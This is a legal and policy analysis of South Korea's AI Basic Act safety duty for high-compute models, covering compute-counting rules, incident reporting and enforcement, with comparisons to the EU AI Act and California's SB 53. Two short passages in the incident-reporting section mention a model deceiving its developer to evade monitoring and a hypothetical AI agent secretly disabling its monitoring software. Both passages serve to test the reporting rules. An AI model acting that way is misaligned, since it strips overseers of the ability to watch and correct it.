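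The developer also has to know how much computation to judge at once. Returns diminish over a long run, so the last tenth of Model M's first run, 0.9 × 10^25 FLOPs, might improve the model's results only a little and look immaterial on its own. Unless the developer has to judge each run as a whole, it could exclude part of any large run from the total in this way.

Still, there is a good case for having an exclusion. The law uses compute as a rough indication of what a model can do, and computation that had no effect on the model is not evidence of that. Suppose two developers produce identical models with 8.5 × 10^25 FLOPs of successful training, but one loses another 2 × 10^25 to faulty hardware. Without an exclusion, only that developer would reach the threshold, although its model would be no more dangerous. Developers would also have to keep records of every crashed job and minor experiment,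 and would have a reason to run fewer experiments. MSIT cannot easily replace the general wording with a complete list of excluded activities, because training methods change faster than ministries revise their notices.

The general wording favours the developer, which knows far more than MSIT about its own runs and has an interest in calling them useless. MSIT could reduce this problem by counting computation that produced parameters the released model uses or starts from, or data on which that model trained, regardless of how much it helped. A developer could apply this test from its records, without measuring performance. Safety training and the whole of a long run would count. Crashed jobs and abandoned models would count only if the developer reused their parameters or outputs.

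Model M would total 1.03 × 10^26 FLOPs under this test and meet the compute condition. But the test would count fine-tuning that achieved nothing and exclude experiments, however much the developer learned from them. MSIT would still need to decide separately how to treat teacher models, recomputation and integer arithmetic.

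## Who must comply, what they must do and how it is enforced

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act places the safety duty on AI business operators. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), these are either developers, which develop and provide AI, or deployers, which use AI that someone else has provided. Customers who only receive the product are users and have no duties. Cooley, an American law firm, warns in a January 2026 overview that these groups do not correspond to the EU's "providers" and "deployers", so a company can't assume its EU classification carries over.

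CCIA (2025), a technology industry association in Washington, objected to the September 2025 draft decree partly because it considered the term "AI business operator" too broad. It asked MSIT to separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build AI into their services.

Article 3(1) of MSIT's draft notice, as BSA described it in August 2026, applies the Article 32 safety duty to the developer of a covered AI and to any operator that substantially modifies an AI so that it becomes covered. A company that sells a translation tool built on someone else's unmodified covered model would normally have no duties under Article 32. The notice was not yet in force when BSA commented, so MSIT could still change this.

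The definition of a developer may leave a gap, because a company that keeps an AI for its own use may argue that it doesn't "provide" the AI. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports a talk in which the lawyer Kang Ji-won raised this problem, using the example of a bank that screens loan applications with AI it built itself. The bank's customer receives a loan, not an AI. Kang did not conclude that such a bank is exempt, but wanted clearer rules to exclude that reading. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs and used it only to write its own software could make the same argument. The argument would be less convincing from a company that already sells other AI, because that company is an operator anyway.

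### When another company takes a model over the threshold

Suppose the developer of Model M, the hypothetical model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters, counts only its first run and post-training, which total 9.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. A second company obtains the model and fine-tunes it with another 0.4 × 10^25 FLOPs. The total is now 1.02 × 10^26 FLOPs, so the modified model meets the compute condition. If it also meets the technology and risk conditions, Article 3(1) of the draft notice would make the second company responsible for the entire safety duty.

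By the formula C = 6ND, this much fine-tuning corresponds to about 1.7 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,000 H100 chips running for 58 days at 40% utilisation. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would take only 2.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, enough to push it over the threshold only if it was already within 0.0024% of the limit. Few companies will be in the second company's position.

The second company might argue that its change was not substantial, because its fine-tuning makes up about 4% of the new total. The draft does not specify how large a change must be to count as substantial, whereas the EU uses a numerical share of the original training compute. If 4% is too little, apparently nobody has the duty, because the original developer's model was below the threshold and the second company made no substantial change. If any change that takes an AI over the threshold counts as substantial,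 the word "substantial" is redundant. BSA is right to ask MSIT for a definition.

Responsibility also depends on the counting rule. If the computation used to produce Model M's synthetic data counts, the model had already reached 1.03 × 10^26 before the second company started. The duty would then fall on the original developer rather than the second company, because the second company's work did not cause the AI to be covered. To find out whether it owes the duty, the second company needs figures that only the original developer has.

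Article 32 requires an operator to manage risks over the AI's whole life cycle, including the original training. BSA's main objection is that a company whose fine-tuning takes a model over the threshold would have to document how the whole model was built, even though fine-tuning doesn't give it access to the model's training data, design, test results or known limitations. The original developer would have no duties under the article because its own model fell short of the threshold.

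BSA proposes limiting the second company's duty to the risks from its modification. It also asks MSIT not to hold the original developer automatically responsible for those risks, because they come from the second company's choice of training methods, data and uses.

The objection is strongest if the second company can use Model M only through the developer's online fine-tuning service. If the developer has published the parameters, the second company can see the design and test the modified model as thoroughly as it likes. It won't have the training data, but it can still learn a good deal about dangerous behaviour.

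BSA's proposal also has a weakness, because the second company would be responsible only for the effects of its 0.4 × 10^25 FLOPs and nobody would be responsible for the effects of the other 9.8 × 10^25. The law already accepts this for the unmodified Model M, but the modified model is above the threshold, and it would be strange if nobody had to assess it as a whole. The risks are also hard to divide. For example, fine-tuning on chemistry papers might be dangerous only because the original model had already been trained on a lot of chemistry.

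A better arrangement would keep the second company responsible for the whole AI and require the original developer to share its test results and known limitations. That might require amending the Act, because Article 32 places no duties on the developer of an AI below the threshold. According to 김, Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said more generally at the same event as Kang that the Act does not adequately address how developers and the companies that operate their AI should share responsibility. One of Jung's examples was a model that works properly when the developer supplies it but becomes faulty through later training or updates.

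A modification might also make an AI covered without adding any training. Suppose a weather model has used 2 × 10^26 FLOPs and meets the technology condition, but people use it only to plan picnics, so it poses no broad and serious risk. If another company connects it to a system that orders evacuations, the model may meet the risk condition. Eichen's account of the guidelines supports this reading, because it includes new deployment environments among the relevant changes. BSA's proposal works much better in this case, because the new risk comes almost entirely from the new use.

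### Managing risks and submitting the results

An operator that owes the duty must first identify, assess and reduce the AI's risks throughout its life cycle. For a general-purpose chatbot, it might identify the risk that someone will use the chatbot to plan an attack. It could then test how much useful help the chatbot gives, train it to refuse such requests and block accounts that keep making them. If the operator adds the ability to make payments after release, it has to consider fraud and costly mistakes that were impossible when the chatbot could only write text.

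The operator must also run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. In practice, it needs a way for users and business customers to report problems, and staff with the authority to switch off a faulty feature. Good records also matter, especially for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Jung noted that an agent can take many steps in a short time, which makes it hard to work out where something went wrong, and recommended keeping records that let a company reconstruct an accident.

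Finally, the operator must submit the results to MSIT. Shin & Kim say the submission covers both the risk work and the management system, and they mention no duty to publish it. By contrast, operators of high-impact AI must post the main points of their risk management plans on their premises or website and keep their documents for five years. Cooley also lists "user protection measures" among the requirements for high-performance AI, but Shin & Kim list these only under Article 34, which concerns high-impact AI.

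Neither Shin & Kim nor BSA mentions a level of risk above which an operator must withhold its AI. The duty seems to be mainly to have a sound process and report on it. An operator that found a serious risk, reduced it by half and truthfully told MSIT about the remainder might well have complied.

### Reporting incidents

The draft notice would add a separate duty to report incidents. Article 2(4), as BSA quotes it, defines an AI-related safety incident as a case in which an AI failure or similar cause makes a risk actually materialise or seriously harms public safety. Under Article 8(3), the operator would have to send MSIT three reports:

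- within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a report that it has happened;
- within 7 days of that first report, an account of the initial response;
- within 15 days of the first report, an account of the outcome, including the cause, the extent of the damage, the removal of any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

If an operator learns of an incident at noon on 1 June and takes the full 24 hours to send the first report, the other two are due on 9 and 17 June. If it reports immediately, each is due a day earlier, which leaves slightly less time to investigate.

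BSA's main criticism is that the definition includes minor incidents. The part about public safety requires serious harm, but the other part relies on the draft's broad definition of risk, which sets no minimum severity. Under a literal reading, a wrong answer that slightly damages someone's reputation could be reportable. BSA warns that MSIT would then have to pick out the dangerous incidents from a large number of trivial ones. BSA wants the definition to list specific harms such as death, serious injury and major property damage.

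BSA also fears that operators would assess fewer risks in order to have fewer incidents to report. This concern is less persuasive because, under the draft definition, a risk exists whether or not the operator has written it down, so leaving it out of the assessment would not remove the duty to report. Operators would have this incentive only if MSIT in practice limited the duty to the risks they had listed.

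BSA cites the EU and California as having more specific definitions, but both definitions include things that BSA's own list leaves out. The EU's includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's includes some cases in which nobody has yet been hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

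Suppose a Korean company's AI agent secretly disables the software that monitors it, and engineers notice before the agent does any damage. This could be the kind of warning that a regulator of advanced AI needs. But it is doubtful that a "risk" has materialised under the draft notice, because no one's life, safety or rights have been harmed. The draft definition may be too broad for small errors and too narrow for near misses, and BSA's version would correct only the first problem.

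BSA asks whether the 24-hour reporting period begins when the operator suspects an incident, reasonably believes that one has occurred or confirms it. BSA prefers confirmation, which would avoid false alarms but would let an operator delay its first report by investigating slowly. Reasonable belief therefore seems a better starting point.

BSA compares the 24 hours with deadlines elsewhere:

| Rules | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
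|---|---|---|
| South Korea's draft notice | 24 hours for the first report | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 10 days if the incident may have caused a death; 2 days for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The comparison makes the Korean draft look stricter than it is. The first Korean report only has to tell MSIT that an incident has happened, and the operator has more time to explain it. In addition, Article 73 concerns the EU's high-risk systems, which are closer to Korea's high-impact AI than to AI covered by a compute threshold. Still, California's 24-hour deadline applies only to emergencies, while the Korean draft would apply the same deadline even to an incident that ended a month before it was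 discovered.

The final report may be harder to deliver on time, because finding out why a large model behaved badly can take longer than 15 days and preventing a recurrence may require retraining. BSA would replace the fixed deadline with "as soon as practicable". Keeping the deadline but allowing extensions would also give the operator time, while still obliging it to tell MSIT what it knew.

BSA also notes that a developer may not hear about an incident in another company's product unless that company tells it. The draft partly addresses this concern, because the 24 hours start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. But BSA's account doesn't mention any duty on the other company to inform the developer. Without one, MSIT might not learn of an incident even if the covered developer complies fully.

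Some AI incidents are also security incidents, such as attacks that exploit a software flaw. BSA therefore asks MSIT to let companies use their existing procedures, for example those based on the US government's NIST Cybersecurity Framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 27035.

### Foreign companies and domestic representatives

The Act applies to conduct outside Korea if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that a foreign company cannot avoid the Act merely by having no office or servers in the country. A model trained entirely in Texas can therefore fall under the safety duty if its developer offers it to users in Korea. Cooley notes exceptions for national security and for AI specified by presidential decree.

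Some foreign companies must also appoint a domestic representative, a person or company in Korea that deals with the government for them. Under Article 36 of the Act and Article 29 of the decree, both in force, this applies to an operator with no address or place of business in Korea that meets any one of four criteria:

- total revenue of at least KRW 1 trillion in the previous year, which Cooley puts at more than US$681 million;
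- revenue of at least KRW 10 billion from AI services in the previous year;
- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine for disobeying an order from MSIT.

MSIT converts foreign revenue at the previous year's average exchange rate, so, as 이 points out, a currency movement can change a company's status. Revenue of US$700 million is KRW 980 billion at 1,400 won to the dollar, just below the first criterion, but KRW 1.015 trillion at 1,450, just above it.

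None of the four criteria for requiring a representative concerns training compute. A foreign start-up could raise enough money to train a model above 10^26 FLOPs before it had much revenue or many Korean users. If it then offered the model in Korea, it could be subject to the safety duty without having to appoint a representative. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by an American think tank, proposes that stricter oversight of foreign firms depend on the designation of the AI system instead of revenue and user numbers. It would make sense to require a representative from any foreign operator whose AI is covered by the safety duty.

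A representative has three tasks, according to 이: submitting the results of the safety duty, asking MSIT to confirm whether an AI is high-impact, and supporting the measures for high-impact AI, which includes checking that documents are accurate and up to date. These tasks do not include reporting incidents, so unless the final notice adds that, a foreign head office would apparently have to meet the 24-hour deadline itself or ask its representative to help voluntarily.

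The representative need not be Korean but should be able to communicate well in Korean. The company must notify MSIT of the representative's contact details and publish them online. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out their tasks, Article 36(3) treats the breach as the company's own. The company therefore remains liable, although Cooley describes the representative as legally responsible for responding to the government.

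Compliance has been slow. By 7 August 2026, Anthropic was the only company that had both appointed a representative and completed its notification, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google had filed an application and was adding to it, and OpenAI had not completed its notification. MSIT planned to meet foreign companies before the end of the year to find out the reasons for the delay and urge them to comply.

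People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the companies were already in regular contact with the government and did not consider the formality urgent. Some may also have been waiting for the law to change. A bill from May 2026 would give a company's Korean subsidiary priority as its representative and require the company to report changes of representative and maintain a permanent contact.

Many large foreign companies already have Korean subsidiaries. An MSIT official told ZDNet Korea that such a company must still appoint a representative if its foreign head office is what actually operates the service. The ministry's position fits the purpose of the rule, since a local sales office may know little about how its parent company trains models. But it is a loose reading of the wording that law firms report, which applies the requirement to companies with no place of business in Korea. The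 National Information Society Agency, a public body, has commissioned a study on who should have to appoint a representative and what the representative should do.

### Investigations, orders and fines

The sanctions are modest. MSIT can investigate an operator and order it to correct or stop what it is doing (Article 40), and an operator that disobeys faces a fine of up to KRW 30 million (Article 43), according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, a guide for start-ups. Cooley converts the maximum to about US$21,000.

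Breaching the safety duty does not seem to be punishable by a fine in itself. Cooley lists the grounds for fines as failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, and violating corrective orders or refusing inspections. Shin & Kim give the sanctions for each of the other duties but name none for the safety duty (Article 32). However, Venture Square describes the power to investigate and issue orders as applying to breaches of operators' duties generally, which would include the safety duty.

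If a foreign developer trained a covered AI and submitted nothing to MSIT, the ministry would have to investigate and order it to submit its results, and could fine it only if it disobeyed. That fine would also meet the fourth criterion for requiring the developer to appoint a representative. If the developer failed to appoint one, it would owe another KRW 20 million, which 이 says is the decree's rate for both first and repeated violations. The two fines would total at most KRW 50 million, or about US$35,000.

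These sums won't deter a large company. For an operator with annual revenue of KRW 1 trillion, the maximum fine of KRW 30 million is about 16 minutes' revenue. Cooley reports that MSIT can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which could cost the company far more. But the fine for defying a suspension order would apparently be no higher than for defying any other order, so the ministry would depend heavily on the company wanting to keep its reputation and Korean customers.

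For now, even these powers are largely on hold. MSIT has announced a grace period of at least one year from the date the Act took effect, until at least 22 January 2027. Cooley mentions the grace period only in connection with fines, but Shin & Kim explain that it also covers investigations and corrective orders. During this period, MSIT will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations.

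Because the grace period suspends investigations and orders to comply as well as fines, MSIT has given up nearly all its formal means of enforcing the safety duty in Article 32 in ordinary cases until 2027. The duty has applied since January 2026, so an operator that ignores it is breaking the law, though it will probably face no penalty.

Companies have mostly asked MSIT about other things. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that MSIT's help desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. This is not surprising, since any company with a generative AI product has to tell its users about it, and very few companies train models on the scale of the Korean threshold.

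There seem to be no public reports of a company submitting results under Article 32 or of MSIT issuing an order for a breach of it. This is weak evidence about compliance, because the results go to the ministry, not the public.

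## How the same model is counted under South Korean, EU and US rules

A developer that offers the same model in South Korea, the EU and the US has to compare the model's training compute with thresholds of 10^26 FLOPs under the Korean decree, 10^25 under the EU's AI Act, and 10^26 operations under the laws of California and New York. The laws also differ in which compute they count toward the threshold and in what happens when a model exceeds it.

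MSIT chose the American figure for the Korean threshold, which makes it ten times the EU's. The cluster of 30,000 H100s that needs almost 100 days to reach the Korean threshold would pass the EU's in less than ten. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU threshold and well below the Korean one. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will increase tenfold in about 20 months.

### Where the rules come from

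ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (November 2026) still gave 10^26 as the figure in the binding Korean decree. The Korean counting rule was only a draft when BSA quoted it in August.

The EU figure is in Article 51(2) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*). Under Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, the total includes compute for work intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (European Commission, *Recital 111*). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, that enforcement has included fines.

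The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the package, mentions no change to the 10^25 figure. The summary could have left out such a change, but that would be odd for so prominent a number. Mayer Brown also gives two different 2026 dates for the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models, whereas the Commission's own download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025.

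The American figure comes from a 2023 executive order that required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then put the same figure into its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the state has amended it so that its main definitions largely match California's.

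Federal law does not appear to have displaced either act. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. ZDNet Korea reported in mid-November 2026 that New York had recently begun registering the companies its act covers, which the state would be unlikely to do if Congress had overridden the act.

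| | South Korea (decree and draft notice) | EU (AI Act and guidelines) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 10^26 or more | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Operations counted | Floating-point; integers not addressed | Floating-point, at any precision; integers not addressed | Integer and floating-point |
| Post-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned; arguable | Counts, including discarded text, unless the data are public | Not mentioned; arguable |
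| Experiments and failed runs | Developer may exclude them if they made no material contribution to performance | Developer may exclude them if only people learned from them | Not mentioned; probably excluded |
| Modified models | Whoever makes a "substantial" change that brings an AI under the duty owes the whole duty; no number | Modifier usually becomes responsible above a third of the original training compute | Fine-tuning adds to the total; the modifier's position is unclear |
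| When to assess the total | No date in the counting rule as BSA quotes it | Before the first large run, then throughout the model's life | From the start of training, if the developer intends to pass the figure |

### Models that can do many things

The EU and California apply their compute thresholds only to models with a wide range of uses. The EU's presumption covers general-purpose models. Under the guidelines' rough test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOPs and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOPs that can only transcribe speech passes this test but is not general-purpose, because its task is too narrow. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOPs can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

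California's law covers "foundation models", which a developer has trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many distinct tasks.

The Korean rules have no such filter, so the weather model is harder to classify there than in the EU. The EU guidelines give a model trained only on weather patterns as an example of one that is not general-purpose, so its training compute is irrelevant. A Californian regulator would very likely reach the same result, since forecasts are not general output.

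### Model M in the EU

The first run of Model M, the hypothetical language model used earlier, takes 9.0 × 10^25 FLOPs, nine times the EU threshold of 10^25. If the run lasts 90 days at a steady speed, it reaches the threshold after ten days. The model is therefore above the threshold whether or not the compute used for post-training, synthetic data and abandoned runs is also counted.

Developers plan large runs and reserve chips well in advance, so the European Commission expects the developer to estimate its compute before the run starts rather than wait for the tenth day. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the total to two significant figures and explaining how it was calculated. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep tracking its compute, including after release.

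That last requirement fits awkwardly with the recital, which describes work done "prior to deployment". Suppose a developer releases a model at 0.98 × 10^25 FLOPs and then trains it further, to 1.02 × 10^25. The guidelines require the developer to notify the Commission, because they treat later versions as the same model and require monitoring throughout its life. The developer could reply that the recital leaves out training after release. The Commission has the better argument, since Article 51 refers to a cumulative amount and sets no cut-off date, and the recital uses the word "includes", so its list of activities need not be exhaustive.

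Model M's total under the guidelines would be 10.3 × 10^25 FLOPs, or 1.0 × 10^26 when rounded. This is the sum of the first run, post-training and 0.5 × 10^25 for synthetic data. The general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to find the ten.

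The 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP used in abandoned runs would normally not count. Developers need not count research that improved the model only through the lessons people drew from it. A run destroyed by a hardware fault contributed nothing to the model, so the general rule doesn't cover it either. But if Model M started from parameters saved from an abandoned run, the compute that produced those parameters would count.

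The guidelines also answer several questions that the Korean draft leaves open. Developers may exclude:

- recomputation done to save memory;
- the training of a teacher model used in distillation;
- the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- tests of a finished model, including red-teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave.

The Korean wording might cover the compute used to train reward models. That compute is plainly "training-related", and a good reward model improves the final model, so the Korean draft's exclusion for computation without a material contribution doesn't obviously apply. A developer could therefore have to count compute in Korea that it may ignore in the EU, even though the Korean threshold is more lenient.

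### Could Korea use the EU's counting rules?

Adopting the guidelines' list would give Korean developers much clearer instructions. Model M's total would then be 1.03 × 10^26 FLOPs, which meets the Korean compute condition. But two of the EU rules would work badly for a model this close to a threshold.

One is the treatment of public synthetic data. The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other material online. The exclusion makes sense for a developer that finds the data online, but it applies regardless of who generated the data. If the developer of Model M published its own synthetic data, it could argue that its total had fallen to 9.8 × 10^25, which is below the Korean threshold but still above the EU one.

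The other is the margin of error. A developer in the EU may use any estimation method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. For a reported total of 10.3 × 10^25, that allows a true value from about 7.2 to 13.4 × 10^25. That whole range is far above 10^25, but it includes values well below and well above 10^26. Korea would need a narrower margin, or a rule about which estimate counts.

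The EU rules also produce close cases with smaller models. A student model that learns from Model M's outputs might use 0.3 × 10^25 FLOPs in its own training, while Model M uses another 0.8 × 10^25 to produce those outputs. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train Model M, but apparently not the compute used to produce the outputs, which are in effect private synthetic data. The student's total is then 1.1 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold but far below the Korean and Californian ones.

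### Model M in California and New York

California's law expressly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". For Model M, these total 9.8 × 10^25 operations, 2% below the threshold.

It is arguable whether the compute used to generate the synthetic data takes Model M over the threshold. The law applies to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Its list of what the total must include does not mention synthetic data, but is not presented as complete. The developer could be said to have used the generating model's compute to train Model M, or only to prepare the data for that training. If that compute counts in full, the total is 10.3 × 10^25 operations and the law covers Model M.

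California's definition gives less reason to count the abandoned runs, because they trained other models and the definition has no phrase like Korea's "all training-related computation". Model M might therefore be covered in Korea because of its abandoned runs but not in California, although both laws have a threshold of 10^26.

Integer arithmetic could produce the opposite result. If Model M's synthetic data came from a model running on integers, a literal Korean count leaves those operations out, while California counts operations of both kinds. If California also counts synthetic data, Model M passes the threshold there, and in Korea its total stays at 9.8 × 10^25 unless some of the abandoned runs count. (In the EU, the guidelines require equal treatment of all floating-point precisions but don't address integers.)

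A training run of exactly 10^26 operations meets South Korea's threshold, which is at least 10^26, but not California's, which is more than 10^26. No one can measure training compute precisely enough for this difference to matter, but it could affect a developer that reports a rounded figure.

California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started to train a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold, so a company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is covered from the first day. If it plans only 9.8 × 10^25, it isn't covered but has to check again whenever it adds post-training. New York's amended definitions should give much the same results for Model M, including the same doubt about its synthetic data.

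### When a second company fine-tunes Model M

The second company in the earlier example fine-tunes Model M with another 0.4 × 10^25 FLOPs, which takes the model over 10^26 FLOPs. Under the Korean draft, that company could be responsible for the whole safety duty.

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, the EU AI Act's term for the company responsible, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same test and says that few modifications are expected to meet it. A third of Model M's EU total of 10.3 × 10^25 is about 3.4 × 10^25. The second company used less than an eighth of that, so it does not become the provider.

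The result can change if the second company doesn't know how much compute went into Model M and cannot estimate it. For a model already classed as posing systemic risk, the European Commission then replaces the usual test with a third of the legal threshold, or about 0.33 × 10^25 FLOPs. The second company used 0.4 × 10^25, so the same fine-tuning makes it the provider of a model with systemic risk. It could avoid this by estimating the total from the number of parameters and training tokens, if those are public, or by getting it from the original developer, though this rule gives that developer no reason to share it.

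The European Commission set its threshold as a share of the original model's training compute because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on 10^12 tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOPs for Model M, which has 400 billion parameters, but only 6 × 10^22 for a model with 10 billion. A fixed threshold would cover someone who modifies the large model but not someone who does the same work on the small one.

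The one-third test leaves a gap near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. If a company uses 0.04 × 10^25 FLOPs to modify another developer's model trained with 0.98 × 10^25, the total passes the threshold, but the company does not become the provider because it used only about 4% of the original compute. The original model is still below the threshold, and its developer has no control over what the other company did. Apparently nobody then has to treat the modified model as posing systemic risk, unless the Commission intervenes. A modification of 0.35 × 10^25 would exceed one third, and the modifier would have to report a total of 1.33 × 10^25 because the guidelines count the compute behind any parameters a model starts from. The Korean draft would handle the smaller modification better if "substantial" meant enough to cross the threshold.

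BSA wants Korea to limit a modifier's duties to the risks of its own change. The EU does something similar for ordinary general-purpose models, where a modifier that becomes the provider need only document the modification and its new training data. But for models with systemic risk, such a modifier takes on all the obligations, because the EU reasons that the original developer couldn't have foreseen the effects of so large a change.

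In California, it is unclear whether the second company is a frontier developer. Fine-tuning adds to a model's total, so the modified Model M seems to be a frontier model at 1.02 × 10^26 operations. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and the second company used only 4% of that amount. On the natural reading, it is not a frontier developer. A regulator could argue that because the law counts the original run toward a modified model's total, the run should count toward the modifier's compute too. But then anyone who did a little fine-tuning on a model already above 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, which the legislature is unlikely to have wanted.

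### What crossing the threshold does

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecast results. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It does not accept the argument that safety measures have made the model harmless, because the obligations exist to require such measures. The obligations continue while the Commission decides. If it accepts the provider's case, the obligations end on the day it informs the provider. The provider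 must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The presumption should become easier to rebut over time. A model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and those keep improving while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOPs until the Commission changes it. In late 2026, the developer of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs could probably show that it is far less capable than the most advanced models. Model M's developer would find this harder because its training compute is more than ten times the threshold, but could still succeed if the model's benchmark results were poor.

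The European Commission may also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Korea has no such power under the conditions in the decree. The highly capable chatbot that is not subject to the Korean duty at 6 × 10^25 FLOPs is already above the EU threshold, and the Commission could still designate an equally capable one trained with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOPs.

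Training a model with more than 10^26 operations has a weaker effect in Korea than crossing the compute threshold does in the EU, because it meets only one of three conditions. The developer judges for itself whether the other two are met and doesn't have to rebut a presumption that the model is dangerous. The EU procedure demands more of the developer, but it ends in a reasoned decision.

California's law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it gives developers no procedure for showing that such a model is weak or safe. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only "large" developers, whose revenue including affiliates exceeded US$500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks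 and face the law's civil penalties of up to US$1 million per violation. New York's act also takes the developer's size into account.

A start-up with revenue of US$200 million that trains a general-purpose chatbot with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs and sells it everywhere would have different duties in each jurisdiction. In the EU, it would have the full obligations for systemic risk unless it persuaded the Commission otherwise. In Korea, it would have the full safety duty if the chatbot met the other two conditions, whatever its revenue. In California, it would have only the lighter duties until the January after its revenue passed US$500 million, when it would become a large frontier developer even if the chatbot had not changed.

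## Who can change the threshold and the counting rules

South Korea's government can raise or lower the 10^26 threshold without a vote in the National Assembly, but it can't stop using training compute as the test, because the Act specifies compute. MSIT therefore had no power to abandon compute as a criterion when BSA asked it to in December 2025. The most it could have done was propose a threshold so high that no AI would reach it.

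### How each layer changes

Only the National Assembly can amend the Act, and it last did so at the end of December 2025. According to Shin & Kim, the parts of that amendment that needed no further rules took effect on 22 January 2026, and the rest, which needed a revised decree, took effect on 21 July. A change to Article 32 that also needed new decree provisions could easily take as long, almost seven months from the vote.

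MSIT drafts changes to the decree and publishes them for comment. The draft then goes through regulatory and legal review, a meeting of vice-ministers and the Cabinet before the President signs it. The original decree took about four and a half months from first draft to effect, including the 40 days for comments reported in Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The 2026 amendment took about two months from draft to final text. MSIT published it on 21 May and took comments until 19 June, and DLA Piper dates the final text to 20 July. Korea's Administrative Procedures Act normally requires at least 40 days for comments on a decree, so two months is close to the practical minimum. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest runs grow by about a quarter in two months, so the government can amend the decree fast enough to keep up with them.

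The minister can issue a notice without going through the Cabinet or the President, after a comment period that normally lasts at least 20 days. In principle, a notice is therefore a quicker way to make a binding rule than a decree. But MSIT published its first draft of the safety notice in September 2025 and still had only a draft eleven months later, which is more than twice as long as the decree took.

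MSIT can revise its guidelines at any time. According to Digital Policy Alert, the safety guideline provides for revision when the law, the technology or the risks change. Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026) reports that the government was already revising its guideline on high-impact AI in September. A new guideline doesn't change anyone's legal duties, but a company would be unwise to ignore it because MSIT also enforces the Act.

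Ministries must send new decrees and notices to the responsible Assembly committee. The Assembly can object that a decree departs from the statute, but its objection does not annul the decree. The Assembly would have to amend the Act to overrule the government on the threshold.

### Whether the decree may add two conditions

Besides setting the compute threshold, the decree limits the safety duty to AI that uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a broad and serious risk, although Article 32(1) mentions only compute. Chambers paraphrases the article as covering AI systems "with cumulative computational power exceeding thresholds set by Presidential Decree". Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI whose cumulative computing volume "meets or exceeds the threshold set by Presidential Decree". The two descriptions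 differ on whether an AI exactly at the threshold is covered, but in both the decree's role is to set the amount of compute.

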